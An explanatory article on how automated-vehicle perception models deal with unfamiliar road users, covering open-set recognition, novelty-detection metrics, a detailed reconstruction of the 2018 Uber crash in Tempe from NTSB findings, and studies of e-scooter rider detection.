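# How safety-critical models handle kinds of road users and situations absent from their training

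## How a model with a fixed list of classes meets a new kind of road user

An automated vehicle's perception model turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the street, which might include a car ahead, a pedestrian at the kerb and a cyclist coming up on the right. Engineers train the model on examples that people have labelled from a fixed list of classes, called its known classes. An unknown object is anything in the scene that belongs to none of them.

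Automated vehicles regularly encounter objects that their models were not trained to recognize. Some are new products, such as e-scooters and delivery robots, while others have long existed but are rare on roads. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), the outline of a research workshop on such hazards, mentions kangaroos, wild boars and smoke on the roadway. According to the outline, most automated vehicles still operate under a closed-world assumption, the assumption that whatever appears on the road will resemble the training data. Open-set recognition and novelty detection are two families of methods that avoid this assumption. Whether they help depends on how the vehicle gets from sensor data to a braking decision.

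### From the sensors to the brakes

A delivery robot, a knee-high box on wheels, might roll off the kerb in front of a car whose perception model has classes only for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. In the classical design, data about the robot pass through a chain of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes stage by stage.

Cameras record the robot's colour and outline. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, returns a cluster of points from the robot's surface. The detector draws a box around the region that seems to hold an object, and a classifier assigns the object a class and a confidence, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the class is correct. Tracking software links the boxes from successive moments into a track, which gives the robot's speed and heading. Motion prediction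 forecasts where the robot will be over the next few seconds. The planner picks a path for the car that avoids those predicted positions, and the control software turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

Much of the class label's effect comes through motion prediction. Waymo, the robotaxi company, explains on its website that its software accounts for differences in how cars, cyclists and pedestrians move. A robot labelled "pedestrian" is therefore predicted to move as a pedestrian does, for example by turning on the spot. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, point out that most forecasting methods receive only the most likely class, without the probabilities of the others. In their example, the perception system mislabels a car as a pedestrian, which makes the forecast of the car's path far less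 certain and can abruptly change the automated vehicle's own plan.

Such errors occur even in ordinary traffic. In a large driving dataset from the company Lyft, Ivanovic and colleagues found that the most likely class changed during observation for 2.1% of all road users and objects. Most of these changes were between a known class and "unknown", but about 14,500 were from one known class to another. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the cases.

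One remedy is to pass the full set of class probabilities to the forecaster. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, compared two nearly identical forecasters on crowded scenes from Tokyo. With the probabilities, the best of five forecasts missed the true path by an average of 0.63 metres over three seconds, compared with 0.72 metres without them. This helps when the model is unsure whether a road user is a car or a cyclist. It helps less with the delivery robot, because the model in our example car can only divide its probabilities among three classes, none of which fits the robot.

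Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an industry shift from the modular chain to end-to-end systems, in which one neural network maps sensor data directly to driving commands. Tesla's Full Self-Driving took this form with version 12 in 2024. Such a network does not need to name objects, but missing examples can still be a problem. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that training on data from whole fleets makes these models more robust in novel situations, but grant that a model trained by imitating human drivers can struggle where examples are sparse or absent. Some systems also still name objects. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's current model supports end-to-end training yet still outputs explicit objects and their attributes, partly so that software on the vehicle can check its decisions.

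### Why an unknown object gets a known name, or none

A closed-set classifier works on the premise that every input belongs to one of its known classes. A typical neural network computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_M)]

Suppose a classifier that knows only pedestrians, cyclists and cars sees a delivery robot and gives it raw scores of 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the classifier outputs "pedestrian". Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, with no option for "none of these". *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes the same problem geometrically. The classifier divides the entire space of possible inputs among its known classes, including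 the vast regions where it had no training examples. It therefore assigns the robot to a known class wherever the robot falls in that space.

A detector can also miss the object altogether. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) explain in *FindMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark for unknown objects, that a detector typically generates around a thousand candidate boxes for an image and discards those whose confidence falls below a threshold. Developers usually choose the threshold that gives the best results on the known classes, and training teaches the detector to treat everything else as background. Nothing in this procedure rewards the detector for keeping a box around an unknown object such as a delivery robot. In an older benchmark that Montoya and colleagues examined, a common detector trained on street scenes produced no box for 59% of the images in one collection of unknown objects.

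The planner will still try to avoid a robot that the detector has misclassified, because the robot has a box, a track and a forecast. If the detector drops the robot instead, the planner has none of these and treats that patch of road as free unless another part of the vehicle reacts. Waymo, for example, lists independent collision-avoidance systems among its backups.

A model can be trained to put things that do not matter in a "background" or "other" class, but this requires examples of them. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), an early paper on the problem, distinguishes "known unknowns", which the training data include as negative examples, from "unknown unknowns", which the data lack. A model can learn to reject litter bins if someone has collected pictures of them, but no one can collect pictures of a vehicle that is not yet on sale.

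### New things, and familiar things that look different

A model can also fail on objects that are on its list. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle whose perception system has learned to recognise cars by day. If a bicycle appears, the system faces a semantic shift, because a bicycle is a new category. If the vehicle drives at night, the system faces a covariate shift, because cars look different in the dark. The paper divides an image's attributes into those that determine its category and those that can vary without changing it. Semantic shift is a change in the distribution of the first group between training and use, and covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the second.

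The distinction matters for what a system should do next. At night the right answer is still on the list, and a better sensor or a closer look may recover it. For a delivery robot no answer on the list is right. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, accordingly advise that the response to a new kind of object should not count on getting a better prediction later. (They call new kinds of objects "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for oddities such as an overturned truck, so the terms need care from one paper to the next.)

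The two shifts occur together on real roads. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 driving scenes in clear weather, cloud, rain, snow and darkness, some with unknown objects such as ladders and shopping carts on or beside the road. They trained models on known classes only, then tested them on routes absent from the training recordings. Even on the known classes, the best model's average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 58% to 41%. An alarm that reacts to any unfamiliar input could therefore go off for a snow-covered car as well as a ladder.

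Unknown objects also differ in how much they resemble the known classes. An e-scooter rider is a near novelty because it looks much like a pedestrian, while a ladder lying in the lane is a far novelty because it resembles nothing on the list. Near novelty is usually harder for a pure classifier, but Montoya and colleagues found more mixed results for detectors. The detectors located near unknowns more often but also mistook them for known classes more often, and they mostly ignored far unknowns. On average, the methods tested correctly identified about 14% of near unknowns. In the most remote group, some kinds of method identified roughly 3% and others 9%. The groups are not perfectly comparable, since the most remote one also involved detectors with different training data, but the detectors missed most unknown objects in every group.

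### Rejection, novelty scores and calibration

Open-set recognition requires a model to classify known classes correctly and reject inputs that belong to none of them. Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, scores how unlike the training data an input is, and need not identify the class of a familiar input. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) places both in a single framework with three related tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that methods that do well at one tend to do well at the other. To combine the two, a system rejects any input whose novelty score exceeds a threshold and otherwise keeps the class label. Object detectors must first separate objects of any kind from the background, a requirement that *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) calls the objectness objective.

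Confidence might seem to offer a free novelty score, since a model ought to be unsure about things it has never met. That depends partly on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines a perfectly calibrated model as one whose confidence is a true probability of being correct:

P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

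*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers ten inputs with 70% confidence. The model is calibrated at that level if it gets seven right, and overconfident if it gets four right. Developers normally measure calibration on known classes, so a good result does not guarantee calibration on unknown objects. If the calibrated model also labels five delivery robots as pedestrians with 70% confidence, all five answers are wrong, and its accuracy at that level drops from 70% to 47% (seven of fifteen).

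### Fifteen scores and two ways to grade them

Suppose a novelty detector assigns scores from 0 to 100 to fifteen inputs, where higher means stranger. The numbers are invented.

- Ten known inputs: 4, 9, 13, 18, 26, 31, 35, 42, 47, 55
- Five unknown inputs: 22, 71, 78, 84, 93

Four of the unknown inputs score well above all the known ones. The one that scores 22, perhaps an e-scooter rider who looks like a pedestrian, falls in the middle of the known inputs. The system flags every input that scores at or above a threshold, which someone has to choose.

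| Threshold | Unknown inputs caught | Known inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 60 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 40 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
| 22 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

AUROC measures how well the scores separate unknown inputs from known ones, without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The five unknown and ten known inputs here form 50 pairs. The four high-scoring unknowns outscore the known input in all 40 of their pairs, but the unknown that scored 22 does so in only 4 of its 10. The AUROC is therefore 44/50, or 88%.

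FPR95 is the share of known inputs that the system wrongly flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Catching four of the five unknowns here would be only 80%, so the system must catch all five. That lowers the threshold to 22, which wrongly flags six of the ten known inputs, so the FPR95 is 60%. The lowest-scoring unknown determines this result by itself, while in AUROC it accounts for 6 wrongly ranked pairs out of 50.

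Some papers reverse the convention, as Montoya and colleagues do, and set the threshold so that 95% of known inputs pass. With these scores, the threshold would lie just above 55 and one in five unknown inputs would pass, an error rate of 20%. Readers need to know which version a paper reports to interpret its error rate.

AUROC and FPR95 can disagree on real data. The best method in the DriveOSS tests reached an AUROC of 91.7% with an FPR95 of 32.7%, counted over individual lidar points. Yan and colleagues also applied one simple scoring rule to two lidar networks. The first had an AUROC of 78.8% and an FPR95 of 47%. The second had a slightly higher AUROC of 79.4% but an FPR95 of 99%, so choosing by AUROC would have meant picking the network that flags nearly every familiar point.

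False alarms are a bigger problem on the road than in a balanced test, because known objects far outnumber unknown ones. If a vehicle passes a thousand known objects for every unknown one, an FPR95 of 60% means about 600 false alarms for each correct alarm.

Montoya and colleagues also stress that both measures cover only the objects the detector kept. If the detector had discarded the unknown input that scored 22 as background, the remaining four unknowns would all score above every known input. The AUROC would rise to 100% and the FPR95 would fall to zero, even though the vehicle would have missed a person.

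### Detected, flagged, acted on safely

A benchmark score therefore leaves out much about how a system handles any particular encounter. It also helps to ask whether the system detected the road user at all, even under the wrong label, whether it flagged the road user as unfamiliar, and whether the vehicle then acted safely.

A system that detects that its perception may be wrong needs a fallback, a safer action such as slowing, stopping or asking a remote operator for help, and enough time to carry it out. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed research on safety monitors, components that watch a model in operation and can trigger a corrective action. They found that most of it concerns detecting bad predictions, and much less concerns what to do afterwards. In their example of emergency braking, a vehicle should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and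 one that stopped for every object would be of little use.

Misclassifying a new kind of road user, failing to flag it as unfamiliar, and failing to brake in time can occur in almost any combination. For example, a car may classify a delivery robot as a pedestrian and raise no alarm, yet still brake in time. It may also correctly flag the robot as unfamiliar, but half a second too late to stop.

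## The 2018 Tempe crash and the label "other"

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Unlike a closed-set classifier, its software had a label, "other", for objects outside the known classes, and it applied that label to her more than once, but the car did not slow down for her.

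The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own cameras, radar and lidar. It was driving itself in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. Herzberg was walking from the median on the car's left towards the far kerb, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

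### Five seconds of changing labels

Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and used "other" for anything unknown. The table uses the NTSB's timeline. "Static" means the software expected Herzberg to stay where she was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | static |
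| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | static after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The system never classified the victim as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that it could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB's report can be read that way, but according to the report's clearer analysis section, the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for the possibility that they might cross away from a crosswalk.

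Herzberg was a pedestrian beside a bicycle. Both classes were on the system's list, so she was not strictly an unknown object, but the classifier did not consistently label her as either one.

### How the labels produced wrong forecasts

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane.

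Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the forecast lost Herzberg's movement across the road at each switch. If the label then held for a moment, the software began to build a new history, but it still assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the left lane. Neither the forecast without movement nor the one along the left lane had her entering the car's path.

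The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", because it had no basis for guessing where an unknown object was going. It assumed they would stay where they were. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the investigation, the software did not consider such an object a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. It would not have considered a delivery robot rolling towards the lane a possible obstacle until the robot was in front of the car.

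Even the correct label might not have saved Herzberg. The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict from their observed speed that they would cross, but only while it continuously detected them and classified them as pedestrians. Uber knew that people crossed roads in such places. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operator training included motorised dummies simulating jaywalking pedestrians on a closed course.

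The rule for "other" did its most direct harm 1.5 seconds before impact. Herzberg was by then partly in the car's lane, and the software treated her as stationary, so it planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible and the software detected an emergency.

### Action suppression

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. The jerk limit controlled how quickly the brakes could come on.

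In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no alert when the second began. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that the car might brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist.

If the hazard remained after one second, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

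These rules left the car little chance of avoiding a crash by itself. An emergency was by definition a situation that the permitted braking could not resolve, and in Tempe the one-second wait brought the car almost 19 metres closer. Unless the obstacle moved away or another path opened up, the second check would fail too. The suppression lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and then the alert sounded. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

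The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was already unavoidable.

Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona...*, relayed an early leak that the software had detected Herzberg but decided that "it didn't need to react right away". Readers of *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, a blog post about the press coverage, argued over whether this meant that the car had dismissed her as a false alarm. The NTSB's timeline does not support that reading. The software tracked her as a real object but predicted the wrong path, and the delay then applied as it would have in any emergency.

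### When could the car still have stopped?

The speeds in NTSB's timeline make it possible to estimate the car's distance from the point of impact at each moment. Uber's two limits then give the distance it needed to stop. With an initial speed v, a maximum deceleration a of 7 m/s² and a maximum jerk j of 5 m/s³, the brakes take t = a/j = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, and

stopping distance = v·t − j·t³/6 + (v − j·t²/2)² / (2a)

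At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.9 m/s. If it had started braking then, it would have covered 25.6 metres while the braking built up and its speed fell to about 15 m/s, then another 16.2 metres before it stopped. It would have needed about 42 metres in total and had about 50 available.

| Seconds before impact | Distance available | Distance needed to stop | Result of braking at once, within Uber's limits |
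|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 50 m | 42 m | stops 8 m before Herzberg |
| 1.5 | 28 m | 41 m | hits her at about 30 mph |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 40 m | hits her at about 35 mph |

The actual impact speed was 39 mph. The 8-metre margin in the first row equals 0.4 seconds of driving, so the last chance to stop within the limits passed about 2.2 seconds before impact, one second before the software detected an emergency. When that chance passed, the software was labelling Herzberg a "bicycle" and predicting that she would be in the next lane.

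Without action suppression but with the same braking limits, the car would still have hit her, only about 4 mph more slowly, so action suppression did not cause the collision. The jerk limit made a larger difference, because with 1.2 seconds left the brakes did not have time to reach even their permitted force.

The car could have braked much harder. Tempe police estimated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with no lag, would have stopped it in about 21 metres, just short of Herzberg. With a lag of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

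Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have done better than Uber's software, but Uber had designed the test cars to switch them off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

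### The operator as the fallback

Uber's design relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

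The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. In a re-enactment under the same lighting, an officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

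The design also relied on the operator to stay attentive, which was a foreseeable weakness. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and the NTSB pointed out that better automation makes this problem worse. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras. The software's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful.

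Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the crash, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024), an analysis of responsibility for AI-based systems. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported.

### Was the rule for "other" to blame?

The crash suggests that a label for unknown objects is of little use without a safe rule for responding to them. Uber's software labelled Herzberg "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact. A person walking at a normal pace covers more than a metre in that second, enough for lidar to show that the object was moving towards the car's lane. At the end of it, the car was still about 80 metres from the crossing point. If it had then braked gently, at 2 m/s², it would have arrived about a second later and at roughly 20 mph. Herzberg would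 have had more time to get clear, and the software would have had more time to correct its forecast. A rule that slowed the car for unknown objects moving towards its lane could have helped without emergency braking, though it would also have slowed the car for many harmless things.

The rule for "other" was only part of the problem. Mislabelling Herzberg as a known type of object contributed at least as much. At the last moment when the car could have stopped within Uber's braking limits, the software was labelling her a bicycle, so a better rule for unknown objects would not have applied.

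Keeping the tracking history through every change of label would have addressed both. One participant in the discussion under *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* argued that the car would then have detected an object on a collision course, whatever it was, with plenty of time to brake. Another replied that a tracker must first identify the same object from one moment to the next, which is hard without good classification, especially for a bicycle seen from the side.

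*Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) offers some evidence that a tracker can keep following an object while its label changes. In its test, an object's label could change several times as the tracker's estimate of its size grew, but the object remained a single track. The most frequent label was correct for 47 of 48 tracks. The exception was a cyclist heading straight for the sensor, who looked as narrow as a pedestrian. The sensors were mounted on urban infrastructure, which makes tracking easier than from a moving car.

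History alone might not have been enough for the software to predict Herzberg's path correctly. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it had a short history for her and still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. A longer history would have shown her sideways movement more clearly, but the NTSB's timeline is not enough to tell whether that movement would have outweighed the goal attached to the label.

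Another approach is to require stable labels. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which cites the Tempe crash, gives an example of a requirement that engineers can check automatically: the system must assign each new object a class within one second and not change it until the object disappears. A looser version requires the correct class in at least four of every five frames. Uber's software would have failed the strict version, so such a test could have exposed the problem before the crash. But passing it would not have guaranteed safety. If the software had consistently labeled Herzberg a "vehicle", it would have met the strict version as worded while still predicting that she would continue along the left lane.

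### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a maximum speed of 25 mph. By then it had changed most of the rules that had failed in Tempe:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them in the forecast.
- Pedestrians away from a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing the road.
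- Action suppression was gone, and the car would brake hard even if it could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency.
- Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

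Even if the software had recognised the danger just as late, the higher jerk limit would have reduced the impact speed in Tempe. With the 7 m/s² deceleration limit unchanged, braking at 1.2 seconds would have lowered it to about 23 mph, compared with 35 mph under the old jerk limit.

Uber reported that removing action suppression had not increased hard braking for false alarms. That result came from driving at no more than 25 mph, where a car has more time to check an uncertain detection, so it is weak evidence about braking on the 45 mph roads where Uber had been testing.

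At NTSB's request, Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking in time to prevent the crash. This is good evidence that the new software would have handled this crossing, but weaker evidence about how it would handle unknown objects, because it recognised Herzberg correctly and never had to rely on the label "other". NTSB notes that the simulated version included other changes, so the result does not show how much the retained tracking history contributed. Neither NTSB report describes a new rule for objects that stay "other" throughout an encounter.

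## E-scooter riders in detectors trained before e-scooters were common

A detector can be wrong about an e-scooter rider even when it consistently gives the rider a single plausible label, unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg. Someone standing on an e-scooter looks much like someone on foot, so a detector whose training data contain no e-scooters may label the rider "person" in frame after frame, with high confidence and without flagging a problem.

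### Why "person" is not enough

Many detectors learn from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs published in 2014. Its 80 classes include people but not e-scooters, which rental companies began putting on city streets in large numbers around 2018. *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) reports that a COCO-trained YOLOv3 detector labelled e-scooter riders in street video as "person".

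Later datasets still have gaps in their coverage of e-scooter riders. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) reports that some open image datasets put pedestrians and the riders of small vehicles into one "person" class, and that others leave e-scooters out. Datasets with a scooter class can have very few labels for it. *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) lists a few dozen scooter labels, compared with tens of thousands for pedestrians.

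"Person" is the correct COCO label for an e-scooter rider. The error occurs when the motion prediction system treats "person" as "pedestrian" and predicts that the rider will walk. A novelty alarm is also unlikely to go off, because the rider's head, arms and legs look like those in the training data, and classifiers are often confident even about things that fit their classes far less well.

In two seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 metres, while an e-scooter at 20 km/h covers about 11. Suppose a car is two seconds from a point that someone is approaching from the side, 10 metres from the car's path. A pedestrian would still be more than 7 metres short when the car went by, so the car would have no reason to brake, but an e-scooter rider would be right in front of it. *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues,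 2022) puts the top speed of e-scooters at 45 km/h, at which a rider covers 25 metres in two seconds.

The size of the error in a real car depends on how much the forecaster relies on the class instead of measured speed. The error is likely to be largest when the rider has just come out from behind a van and has no track yet. Even when the speed is right, the label can lead to wrong assumptions about how the rider will stop and turn. Rasch and Pai cite earlier research in which e-scooterists, cyclists and pedestrians differed in speed, choice of route and braking distance.

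### Classifying every "person" again

Apurv and colleagues kept the old detector and added a second classifier behind it. YOLOv3 first draws a box around each person. Most of the scooter lies outside that box, below the body or to one side, so the software enlarges it:

(x, y, w, h) → (x − w, y, 3w, 1.25h)

Here x and y are the coordinates of the top left corner, w is the width and h is the height. The new box is three times as wide and a quarter taller, with all the extra height added at the bottom. A small network called MobileNetV2 then classifies the enlarged crop by whether it shows an e-scooter rider.

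To train this network, the researchers recorded 83 encounters with riders from a car with six cameras and added 229 pictures from the web. They used YOLOv3 to crop out the people and sorted the crops by hand. Gilroy and colleagues, who reused the dataset, count 21,454 images in it, half of them showing riders. Many of the images are similar views of the same few riders, because the cameras took ten pictures a second.

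On test crops from a different day, the second network was right about 91% of the time. That figure leaves out everyone whom YOLOv3 failed to find, so the researchers also ran the whole pipeline on 276 full images containing 171 riders:

| Outcome | Riders |
|---|---|
| Found and labelled as e-scooter riders | 127 |
| Found but labelled as pedestrians | 13 |
| Never found | 31 |

The pipeline therefore recognised 74% of the riders. YOLOv3 alone would have detected the same 140 riders but classified them all as people. The second network produced few false alarms, misclassifying only 6 of the 622 other people it processed. But all 276 images came from 12 encounters, so the percentages could easily change with a different set of riders.

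YOLOv3 found 82% of the riders but only 63% of the other people in these images. One likely reason is that the researchers took the images from encounters with riders, who were often near the car while many pedestrians were far in the background. Still, the result fits Montoya and colleagues' finding that near novelty was easier to detect and to mislabel.

The second network cannot recover the 31 riders that YOLOv3 missed, because it examines only the crops that YOLOv3 passes on. It also does not detect novelty, so it would have to classify a person on a monowheel as either an e-scooter rider or not an e-scooter rider.

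### Riders hidden behind other things

City riders often pass behind parked cars. If a car hides a rider's legs, YOLOv3 draws a short box around the upper body, and even a box a quarter taller may not reach the scooter. Gilroy and colleagues built a test for such cases from 543 images of e-scooter riders and 587 of pedestrians and cyclists, with anywhere from none to 99% of the body hidden. In many images, they had pasted an obstacle over a photograph from the web.

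Apurv and colleagues' method got 43.9% of these 1,130 images right. Gilroy and colleagues used a different person detector and a larger second network. They also extended the box further downwards whenever its height was less than 2.5 times its width, a sign that something may be hiding the legs. Accuracy rose to 59.9%. They report this as a "15.93% improvement", but the figure is in percentage points. The new method got about 36% more images right.

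Most of the gain came from the new detector and the new box rule. When the researchers put the larger network into the old pipeline and changed nothing else, accuracy rose only to 46.0%. The experiment does not show how much the box rule contributed by itself.

Even 59.9% is modest, since a program that always answered "not an e-scooter rider" would score 52% on this mix of images. The old method scored lower than that, perhaps partly because its detector failed to find heavily hidden people at all. But the test includes people who are 99% hidden, which makes it much harder than an ordinary street, so the score does not estimate how often a car would fail there.

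### What changes when e-scooters have their own class

For MicroVision, Rasch and Pai filmed the streets and cycle paths of Gothenburg over a year while riding an e-scooter, cycling and walking. The dataset has 8,706 images, with separate classes for e-scooterists (rider and scooter together) and riderless e-scooters. They trained three detectors on it and tested them on scenes they had kept out of training. The scores of the best one, RF-DETR, are below. "Small" means an area below 96 × 96 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide.

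| Class | Labelled examples | Average precision | Small objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooterist | 5,091 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Cyclist | 4,772 | 0.813 | 0.332 |
| E-scooter without rider | 3,682 | 0.702 | 0.226 |
| Pedestrian | 17,032 | 0.629 | 0.438 |
| Bicycle without rider | 4,289 | 0.597 | 0.233 |

Average precision combines recall, the share of real riders that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its "e-scooterist" boxes that are right. Suppose a detector draws four such boxes in images that contain three riders. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1/1 when the detector has found one rider, 2/2 when it has found two and 3/4 when it has found all three. The average of these values is 0.92. (Benchmarks differ slightly in how they average.)

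A detector's box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box closely enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far left has an overlap of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. MicroVision scores detectors at ten required overlaps, from 0.50 to 0.95, and averages the results. The misplaced box would count as correct at four of the ten, so a low score can mean imprecise boxes as well as missed riders.

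RF-DETR's mean average precision, the average over all classes, is 0.726. This matches the five class scores, but the paper's abstract gives 0.723.

E-scooter riders received the highest score of any class, well above pedestrians, even though pedestrians had more than three times as many examples. This suggests that e-scooter riders are not especially hard to recognise and that the older detectors mainly lacked labelled examples of them. The data came from one city, mostly in daylight and good weather, and the cameras were at handlebar height, so a detector in a car at night could do much worse.

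Detection is still weak at a distance, as the scores for small objects show. Rasch and Pai point out that distant road users usually pose less immediate risk. That is less reassuring for fast road users, because a rider at 20 km/h is about four times as far from the crossing point as a pedestrian who will reach it at the same time.

MicroVision's annotators labelled anyone pushing a bicycle, as Herzberg was, as two objects, a pedestrian and a bicycle. One of the detectors, YOLO11, learned to find both but sometimes also added a "cyclist" box, which could again leave a forecaster with two incompatible predictions.

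A detector trained on MicroVision can still choose only from a fixed list of classes. Rasch and Pai left large delivery cargo cycles off the list because these were rare in the recordings, and monowheels are missing too. The detector may well label a cargo cycle as the most similar class on the list, as COCO-trained detectors did with e-scooters.

The three studies' scores measure different things, so they can't be used to show steady progress or to rank the methods. The 74% from Apurv and colleagues is the share of riders that a pipeline detected and identified. The 59.9% from Gilroy and colleagues is the share of correct classifications among riders and other people, many of them deliberately shown partly hidden. The 0.726 from MicroVision is an average over five classes and penalises loosely fitting bounding boxes. Even two scores called "average precision" may not be comparable. The driving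 dataset *nuScenes* (2019) ignores box overlap and counts a detection as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre, using limits from 0.5 to 4 metres.

### Rare classes in lidar, and other new road users

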